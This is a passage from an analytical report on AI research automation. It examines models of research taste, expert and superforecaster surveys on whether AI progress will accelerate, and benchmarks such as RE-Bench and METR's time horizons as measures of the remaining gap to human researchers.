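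Because taste multiplies everything else, it also raises the limit that compute sets on progress. In the earlier example, scarce chips limited software progress to 32 times today's speed. A fourteenfold gain in taste would raise that limit to about 440 times. How much chips limit progress therefore depends partly on how good taste can get.

In the model, a company's overall research taste is the average across its researchers, with AI replacing everyone it can beat. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then quickly once the whole company relies on AI's judgement. It probably undervalues the few people at the top today, since they also set directions for everyone else.

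### Whether taste could feed on itself

Better taste speeds up research, and the improved software then produces AI with better taste. In the model's median case, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by about 19%, so software must become 16 times as efficient before taste doubles. By then the easier discoveries have gone, and software progress at the same pace takes 2.4 times as much research effort. Doubled taste supplies only 2 times as much:

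2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2

The next doubling of taste therefore takes 20% longer than the last, and gains in taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling instead came sooner than the one before, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity".

The rate of 19% per doubling is about 1.35 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. This is much the same kind of evidence as Greenblatt's exam scores, so the two figures could easily share an error. The rate also greatly affects the model's forecast. When *TasteVal* put the recent growth in its own measure of taste into the model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. *TasteVal* calls this a naive extrapolation, partly because its tasks are easy to check and need only one chip.

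Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model less than its forecasts of when automation will arrive. He thinks disagreements about how to model the period after automation matter more than the value of any one input.

### What an upper limit does

Without a limit, the exponential formula gives absurdly high values, such as a taste of 480,000 at 30 SDs above the median. The AI Futures Project therefore sets a maximum. The curve stays almost exponential near the human range and flattens as AI approaches the maximum.

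A simple formula shows the effect, though its exact shape is only an illustration. If *x* is the taste that the exponential gives and *L* is the limit,

taste = L × x ÷ (L + x)

The result is close to *x* when *x* is much smaller than *L*, and close to *L* when *x* is much larger. If the limit is 100 times the taste of the best human, or 370 times the median, nine SDs give 370 × 51 ÷ 421, or about 45 instead of 51. The table compares this limit with a higher and a lower one.

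| SDs above the median | No limit | Limit 1,000× the best human | Limit 100× | Limit 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 9 | 51 | 50 | 45 | 21 |
| 12 | 187 | 178 | 124 | 31 |

At nine standard deviations, a distant limit barely reduces research taste, while a limit of ten times the best human cuts it by more than half. The AI Futures Project reports that limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't greatly affect the rise to superintelligence. That is largely because it places the limits far away, and there is little evidence for doing so.

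In the earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that better choice of experiments alone could take AI to 1,000 times or more above the best humans. They argued that returns don't seem to shrink sharply near the top of the human range and that nothing suggests people are near the limits of intelligence. At 3.7 times per three SDs, a thousandfold improvement on the best human is almost 16 SDs. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, that would take 13 OOMs, more than the 11 OOMs in the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for all the software progress left after automation. So the two estimates are consistent only if the limit of software is further away than Davidson and Houlden's central figure, or if AI gains taste faster than Greenblatt assumed.

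### How much the survey can support

The taste figures in the December model draw on answers from twelve people. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the gain per SD should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of the two gains was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both are close to 1, so an exponential curve seems a fair description of how these people see their colleagues.

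The survey had twelve answers, so one or two unusual respondents could shift the result. The extrapolation magnifies any error because it cubes the ratio between the top and the median. If the true ratio is 2 instead of 3.7, an AI at nine SDs has a taste of 8. A ratio of 3.25, the figure from the earlier survey, gives 34, and a ratio of 6 gives 216.

The estimate also depends on how large a group respondents had in mind when they described "the best researcher." If it was 100 people they knew, the 3.7 would cover only 2.3 SDs, and taste at nine SDs would rise from 50 to about 157.

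The answers are opinions about colleagues, whose taste nobody had measured. People notice successful experiments, and a researcher can succeed through luck, a good team or a larger share of the chips. These would make the gap in taste look wider than it is. But AI companies hire only strong researchers, so the gap is probably wider across the whole field than inside one company.

The eight respondents to the earlier survey were also friends of the forecasters and may have shared their outlook. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed an overall gap of 4x, so the median answer of 6.25x at least moved them away from their guess.

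The most serious weakness is that the questions were about people. The answers estimate how much better the best human judgement is than ordinary human judgement, which respondents may know quite well, but every estimate of ability above the best human comes from the formula.

### Arguments for a high ceiling

Kokotajlo gave the main argument for continuing the curve in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a forum comment. The very best researchers may learn about ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, even though their brains, genes and amount of experience are almost the same. If such small differences produce such a large gain, a human population trillions of times bigger should contain people at least ten times better than the best alive. Artificial minds could also differ from human ones a thousandfold in size or experience, and only a tiny part of that range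 has ever evolved, so it would be surprising if human brains were just below the limit.

Kokotajlo thinks the distribution of human taste has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme performers are more common than a bell curve would predict. A hard limit near the human range should instead bunch the best researchers just below it. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for centuries will probably last for centuries more. They guess by analogy that the best possible human researcher is about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their colleagues. They call this highly speculative, and are confident only that the limit probably isn't exactly at the level of the best person anyone has met.

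That modest claim seems right, but the ceiling could still be fairly low. If the limit were five times the best human's taste, today's researchers would show little bunching, but taste could never reach 50 times the median. The tail may also exaggerate differences in judgement, for the same reasons the survey answers might.

Chess and Go show that AI can far surpass the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, could study for billions of years without matching the best programs. This rules out the idea that human experts are generally near the limit of what is possible. But games are unusually well suited to AI learning. The rules never change, the result is clear, and a program can play itself millions of times at little cost. In AI research, a company might have to wait weeks for a single large experiment, and the result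 could still be ambiguous.

### Noise, ideas and scarce feedback

Taste may have little room to improve if results are as noisy as one of Forethought's interviewees believed. *TasteVal* partly tests this. It asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and re-ran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much scores vary by chance. A forecaster who knew every experiment's average score would still have about a third of the error of one who always guessed that the next score would equal the last. Models had already closed half the gap between that simple guess and this minimum error, so their remaining error could shrink by about half at most. The true minimum is probably higher, because the re-runs didn't include differences in how a programmer might carry out the same instructions.

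The ceiling for this skill is therefore close. It doesn't limit taste as a whole, because a researcher mostly needs to know which experiment is better on average, and chance matters less for that. But noise still means that learning takes more experiments. When improvements become half as large, telling them apart from luck takes about four times as many runs, and even a more intelligent researcher would need them. TasteVal's best model already needed less compute than its human experts to reach the same scores, so those experts were not at the limit, at least on small, clean problems.

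The supply of good ideas could also set a limit. *Pseudocode for the model*, a rough early draft by Lifland, defines taste differently from the later model. A team with a taste of 50 looks at 50 random experiments from a pool of 10,000 and runs the most promising one for the time it takes. How much this helps depends on how widely experiments differ in value. With a moderate spread (a bell curve in the natural logarithm of value, with a standard deviation of one), the best of 50 is typically worth about 9 times a random choice, and the best in the whole pool about 45 times. With twice the spread, the best in the pool is worth around 2,000 times a random choice.

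Nobody choosing from a pool like this can do better than its best experiment, however good their judgement. The later model's exponential has no such maximum, so it needs a separate limit. A brilliant researcher could think of experiments outside the pool, so the draft probably sets the ceiling too low.

Scarce feedback may be the harder problem. Taste comes largely from seeing which experiments worked, and it can go out of date as models grow and methods change. An AI with excellent judgement about small models might have to relearn it at each new scale, where experiments are few and expensive. In a reply to Kokotajlo's comment, Greenblatt suggested training AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, and then running only the experiments whose outcomes were uncertain and useful. No person could practise on that many. The method should work best where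 companies already have plenty of results to train on, but the largest training runs provide very few.

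## August 2025 to mid-2026: what expert panels and interviews predicted

The estimates of how far AI could surpass human researchers relied on guesses by a few forecasters and on a dozen people's opinions of their colleagues. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a narrower pilot survey. They asked two quite different groups of forecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple within a few years, and which test results would change their minds.

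### Six years of progress in two

METR and the institute recruited 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts specialised more in forecasting AI than in building it. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a related field, and three more had done some machine-learning research. METR acknowledges that these experts don't represent AI specialists in general.

The main question was whether, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The growth between an older and a newer model is the factor by which the older model's developers would have to increase their computing power to match the newer model. Forecasters had to assume that these developers kept their algorithms and had about three months to adapt to the extra compute.

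No single test suits two very different models, so it is hard to say when they perform equally well. METR dealt with this by imagining a panel of experts who would judge how much economic value each model could produce. This seems sensible, but forecasters had to predict a quantity nobody had measured in that way. Their written explanations suggest that some of them understood the terms differently.

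The median expert gave a 20% chance of the threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. They thought a rapid speed-up was more likely in the improvements companies make after the main training run.

The deadline makes the question stricter than it looks. If progress continued at the old pace through 2027, 2028 alone would have to bring five years' worth of progress. A forecaster who expected an enormous acceleration in 2030 could therefore still answer close to zero.

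### Why a month of research counted for more than a day

Forecasters also answered the question assuming that AI had reached various milestones, such as outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects or scoring above human level on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. Each RE-Bench task takes a person about a day.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
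| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above people on RE-Bench | little change | little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | more likely than not | some much more sceptical |

The RE-Bench result made little difference partly because many forecasters already expected it by 2027. A forecaster's overall probability is an average over the cases where the milestone happens and where it doesn't, so an expected result can't raise it much. Suppose a superforecaster gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will get the high score. Even if acceleration were impossible without that score, its probability given the score could be at most

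0.08 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 9%

By the same reasoning, a forecaster who moved from 8% to 18% must have given the month-long milestone at most a 44% chance (0.08 ÷ 0.18). This rule doesn't have to hold exactly for a group's medians, but they suggest that most superforecasters were far from sure AI would reach that milestone in time.

Forecasters also doubted that RE-Bench covered the right skills. One thought developers would train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, without making their systems better at research in general. Another cited Owen's interviews as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning matter a great deal, and thought RE-Bench captured neither well. The month-long projects seemed harder and closer to real research. The superforecasters were apparently willing to change their minds, but only if a result surprised them and resembled the work in question.

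METR concluded that the month-long result would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but only the superforecasters changed their forecasts. If success at month-long projects were a strong sign of coming acceleration, the experts should have changed theirs too, unless they already considered that success almost certain. They may have thought that something else, such as a chip shortage, would still hold progress back. There were also only eight experts, so one or two unusual answers could have hidden a change.

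The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) passed these figures on to policymakers but described forecasters' estimates as rising to 18%, which is true only of the superforecasters. Both groups still saw about a four-in-five chance that progress would not triple in time, even if AI became better than people at a month of research.

AI has since moved towards this milestone. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview did better than human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours. A working month is about four times as long, and research becomes more open-ended as projects get longer.

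The two groups were much further apart on what a threefold acceleration would do to the world. METR chose four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't eliminate the difference. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

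Respondents' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so METR calls some of the pilot's medians fragile. A difference as small as the one between 18% and 20.5% is not meaningful in a sample of this size.

### A panel of 339 experts

Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute was building a much larger panel, which began work in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three monthly surveys and wrote explanations for their forecasts.

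The AI Impacts surveys polled different groups of people in different years, whereas this panel keeps the same members. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and show who responds best to new evidence.

The early answers showed wide disagreement among the experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. On questions where experts could give a range, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy gave similar forecasts on average.

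### How a share of votes became a probability

One question in the first survey seemed to show how many experts expected AI to stall. The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee, but nearly all scientific breakthroughs would still depend on people. In the "rapid" one, AI would be better than any human software engineer and could do years of research in days or weeks. The "moderate" scenario fell between the two.

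Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each version best matched reality. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance that AI would level off close to its current abilities.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that the predicted share of a panel voting for an outcome isn't the probability of that outcome. Suppose one forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that everyone would recognise it if it came. Another is certain of a borderline outcome that 23% of the panel would call rapid. Both could answer 23%, even though the second thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. The first could also answer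 0%, the most likely share of votes. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Anyone who thinks an eruption is slightly less likely than not should answer 0%.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that asking people to predict others' future judgements is a way to reward good forecasts on questions with no objective answer. Murphy still thought the figures could be read as the probability that reality best matches each version. That reading holds if every panelist reports the average vote share they expect, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will pick that version. It fails for panelists who report the single most likely share, and the published answers don't show which method each panelist used. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to describe the 23% as a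 predicted share of panelists.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow version included a lot of progress, which might have led panelists to predict more. No option described AI standing still. Murphy answered that "best matching" covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow version had already come true. Panelists who disagree this much about what AI can do today can't give comparable estimates of how much room is left. The 28% doesn't measure how many experts expected AI to hit a ceiling soon.

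### Wave 4: forecasts about AI research

The institute designed its fourth survey, Wave 4, around the idea that AI could speed up its own development. Panelists answered it between 20 November and 20 December 2025. One question was about the highest score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming contest problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

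The median expert had expected it to take five years for AI to score 33%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had done so by the time the results came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Forecasts had varied widely, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. Each is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the median forecast for 2026 was about two problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey began, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The reader concluded that GPT-5.2 had added only two problems to what AI could already do. This seems a little unfair, since no single earlier model had solved more than one.

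Luck probably doesn't explain the miss either. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time. But the forecast is about the best score from any model, and that score stands even if later problem sets turn out harder, so there are many chances for a lucky one. The result shows that the median expert underestimated progress on this test, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the error was, and programming contests are a small part of AI research.

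The other questions in Wave 4 were less directly about research. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, and top AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40% over five years, to $20 million. If a company replaced most of its researchers with AI, its value per employee might rise far more than that, so the forecast could mean that most experts didn't expect this by 2030. It could equally mean that they expected share prices to fall, as the experts who saw an investment bubble did.

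### Wave 8: when AI will match professionals

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

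The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happened at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, which drops the condition. The overall chance by 2050 is only

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Experts also put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065, which makes the overall chances about 20% and 60%. The date with even odds would therefore be in the late 2050s. (Medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, so this is approximate.)

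Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047. They also expected faster progress than the experts did on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks AI can do by how many hours they take skilled humans. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters had been the more cautious group.

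The median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth that experts had forecast for the rest of the year had already happened.

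Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first survey about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10, the average forecast among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. After nine months of rapid progress, about three quarters of all repeat respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

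### Company researchers and academics

The panel's forecasts hardly depended on profession, but Field and colleagues found a clear divide when they interviewed researchers about AI that improves AI. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from nonprofits. The interviewers found ten through personal contacts and recommendations, and the rest through publications and conference workshops on related subjects.

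Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea beforehand. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student.

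Company researchers said they often discussed the subject, with encouragement from their leaders, and had watched earlier arguments against fast progress fail. In universities, some people worried that raising the subject could make them look like cranks or lose them funding. The companies' researchers might therefore be better informed, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Neither group's view is good evidence without the reasons behind it.

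The panel may have missed this divide because its questions covered AI in general and its industry group probably included people from outside the five companies that Field and colleagues counted as leading.

Field and colleagues recorded possible limits on automated research in 16 of the interviews. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power, though some saw the shortage as an engineering problem that companies could solve. Five mentioned data. One company researcher saw no definite limit except perhaps data, which they thought determines "the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

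Fifteen interviewees separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Several arguments concerned research taste, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. Two of the fifteen thought this was the real difficulty, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. Another interviewee said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data. One company researcher thought the turning point would come when a model could reliably rank its own answers, because human time would then stop limiting progress.

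The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because Field alone decided on the categories and Claude sorted the interviewees for the charts. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expect companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves, while in the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expect this of companies. In one passage, all but one interviewee accept that AI could improve itself, but in another, two clearly reject the idea.

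If companies do keep their best systems private, outside forecasters will have to judge the remaining headroom from older and weaker ones.

### Why the same evidence leads to different forecasts

Georgetown's workshop in July 2025 brought both camps together for a day and a half, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold. If a company announced that AI now does 80% of its research tasks and that progress has doubled in speed, the announcement would fit all four of the pictures the report describes.

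| Picture | What would happen next |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster progress soon automates the other 20%, and the pace keeps rising |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the work, but each improvement is harder to find and progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | The other 20% resists automation and limits the total speed-up to five times |
| Expanding pie | Further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do |

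In the last picture progress may be very fast, but people remain essential because the job keeps growing.

The two camps would also interpret the 80% differently. People who expect fast progress see a rising share of automated tasks as a sign that the rest will follow, while those who expect slow progress think AI has taken the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, and is getting closer to the ones that will hold it up. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them, and whether researchers keep finding new tasks for themselves. They warn that evidence about the hardest tasks may arrive only shortly before full automation.

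The METR pilot gives some reason to be more hopeful that evidence can settle disagreements. Superforecasters said which result would change their forecast before anybody knew whether it would happen, which makes the result harder to explain away later. The approach is limited because a milestone can settle an argument only if both sides think it matters, and the experts' answer was nearly unchanged.

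Workshop participants also disagreed about whether AI that was excellent at AI research would be good at anything else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected it to need a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each field. Similar doubts may explain why superforecasters in the pilot could accept a threefold acceleration of AI and still expect little change in the world's energy use.

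### What the answers can reveal about a ceiling

A high answer to the pilot's question implies a minimum amount of headroom, although the question didn't ask about a ceiling. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, repeating that growth in two years would take 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). A stock of chips that grows 3.3-fold a year would supply about one of them (3.3² ≈ 11), so software would have to supply the other five. Anyone who thought software had only three OOMs left should have answered close to zero. The median expert answered 20%, which is consistent only with giving at least a 20% chance that roughly five OOMs or more remained. Few participants are likely to have worked this out. A company could also reduce the amount needed from software by putting a larger share of its chips into one training run.

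Low answers are much less informative. A superforecaster could give 8% because they think software is near its limit, experiments need more chips, or 2029 is too soon.

The panel's AGI question can't measure headroom above human level, because a system that barely beats 90% of professionals and one that is a thousand times better would both count as AGI. Forecasts of test scores have a similar problem, since no score can exceed 100%, and forecasters also differ on what the scores mean. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But a forecaster who thinks scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work can expect them to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Epoch AI describes this disagreement over what scores mean as a crucial difference between Lifland,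 who expected AGI around 2031, and Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away.

A larger panel wouldn't fix these problems. The AI Futures Project objects to relying on expert opinion because experts don't agree and most don't seem to have thought much about AGI. The interviews partly support this, since one PhD student doubted that even most AI researchers think about AI improving itself. Those who have thought about it most tend to work at AI companies or forecast AI for a living, so a survey's sample is unlikely to be both broad and well prepared.

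Only Toner and colleagues asked directly how far AI could surpass the best researchers, but they collected no estimates. Field and colleagues had 14 prepared questions, including whether interviewees expected an intelligence explosion and which parts they doubted, but none on this. The remark about data and the ceiling was one interviewee's own. In Wave 8, the institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, a question about reaching human level.

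It would be more useful to ask forecasters how many orders of magnitude software would gain before progress fell back to its old pace, assuming full automation of AI research and a fixed stock of chips. Repeating the question with ten times as many chips would help separate people who think software is near its limit from those who think researchers will run out of computing power first.

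## Late 2024 to November 2026: what research tests show about the remaining gap

The closest thing to a measurement of headroom in AI research ability is a test in which AI systems and people attempt the same research tasks. If anyone finds a better solution than the AI's, the AI had room to improve, but if nobody does, a better one may still exist. Showing that no room is left would require proof that no better solution can exist, which researchers almost never have for a task as messy as training a model.

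### RE-Bench and the value of extra time

METR released RE-Bench, its test of research engineering, in November 2024. It has seven tasks, each with a score that the participant tries to improve (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, *RE-Bench*, 2024). In one, the participant rewrites a kernel to run faster on a graphics chip. In another, they use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. In a third, they build a language model that works without division or exponentials, which ordinary designs use constantly.

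Every task starts with a working but weak solution, which scores 0. A strong reference solution scores 1, and better solutions score more than 1. In 71 attempts of eight hours each, 61 experts improved on the weak solution 82% of the time and matched or beat the strong one 24% of the time. A score of 1 is therefore more than most experts achieved in eight hours, but it isn't a ceiling.

Which side did better depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one wrote a faster kernel than any expert did, but the agents gained much less from extra time. In 2024, someone could therefore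 have concluded that AI was past the human ceiling in research engineering or a long way below it, depending on whether they looked only at the two-hour result or only at the 32-hour one.

This pattern outlived the 2024 models. METR found it again in the NanoGPT comparison of July 2026, with money in place of hours.

METR also included RE-Bench in the larger set of tasks behind its time-horizon chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in that set that take a person about a working week. That is five times the length of a RE-Bench attempt, so RE-Bench alone is probably of little use now for telling the leading models apart.

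### What happens when a test fills up

Tests that measure time horizons can still saturate, even though hours have no maximum. METR times skilled people on each task, records which tasks a model completes, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. To locate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly everything, the 50% horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the data hardly constrain it.

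METR ran into this problem in early 2026, even though it had just expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the interval's width to near-saturation. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports for recent models, the interval covers about 13 months of progress. At the older rate, which Cotra gives as a little less than two doublings a year, it covers about two years.

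A made-up example shows how a nearly full test can hide a large difference. Suppose a model's odds of success are

(horizon ÷ task length)^0.86

which makes its 80% horizon a fifth of its 50% horizon. One model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and another has one of 400. On a 16-hour task, the first succeeds 69% of the time and the second 94%. If the set contains only five tasks that long, the first model will complete three or four of them on average and the second nearly all five. A little luck could make the two look equal, although one can handle projects ten times as long. Nothing about the weaker model's score would suggest that so much room remained above it.

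The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. That assumption held up fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons may have overstated how quickly AI was improving.

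The human times are uncertain too. METR bases a task's length on the people who completed it, which leaves out those who failed, and it had to estimate the length of some tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for these problems changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

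The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore much better known than its current length. METR's pilot survey asked about month-long projects, which take roughly 160 working hours. From a horizon of 40 hours, AI would reach that length in two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace. If the true horizon is 2.3 times lower, it would take nearly a year, and if it is 2.3 times higher, only three months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error in the growth rate. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

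### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some in which success depends on judgement. It still graded tasks by how long they take people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. They conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are both growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

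But models fell short on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

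Designing a test is real AI research, and METR's staff know how to recognize a good one, so the first result deserves some weight. But a verdict of "not useful" doesn't show whether the designs were nearly good enough or hopeless, and one group's standards may be unusually high. The philosophical arguments are further from a laboratory's daily work, but they isolate the skill of telling good reasoning from bad when no experiment can settle the matter, which researchers also need when they choose a direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short.

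The way companies train models plausibly explains the split. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code millions of times for very little money, but it may take a year to find out whether a single research agenda was any good. Epoch AI found a similar division in its own data. It detected an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, in which models get no outside tools, though it had only about a year of older data to compare with.

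The same difference makes the remaining gap hard to measure. A test designer can score a short coding task automatically and time a dozen people on it. Timing a task of several weeks requires someone to work on it for that long, so designers increasingly guess how long it would take, as Cotra notes of METR's longest tasks. If the task is also open-ended, experts have to read and grade every answer, and they may disagree. The easiest tests to run cover the skills at which AI is already strongest, so a forecaster who relies on them will tend to underestimate how much room is left.

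Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, including the two that lead its index of test performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The second comparison, from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), is between horizons calculated from test scores and figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. For the leading models of 1 September 2026, the test scores imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real research work and 177 times Google's, which makes the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares test and company figures for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

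Measurement error in the human times can't explain ratios this large, but the ratios don't compare like with like. The 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch's index, not measured by METR. Some real requests are also impossible for anyone to carry out, an objection Naam takes up. If more than one request in five were impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 80% success, and its 80% horizon would be zero. Still, it seems very likely that a model near the top of METR's chart has much more room to improve on messy work than on the chart's tasks.

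### Do models prefer the proposals that researchers prefer?

Research taste is probably the part of the cycle where the gap matters most. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, tested one part of it, whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals presented in Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote a question that could have prompted it. They then discarded poor questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. One was what research would help a company whose defences do well in tests but fail against new attacks. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question.

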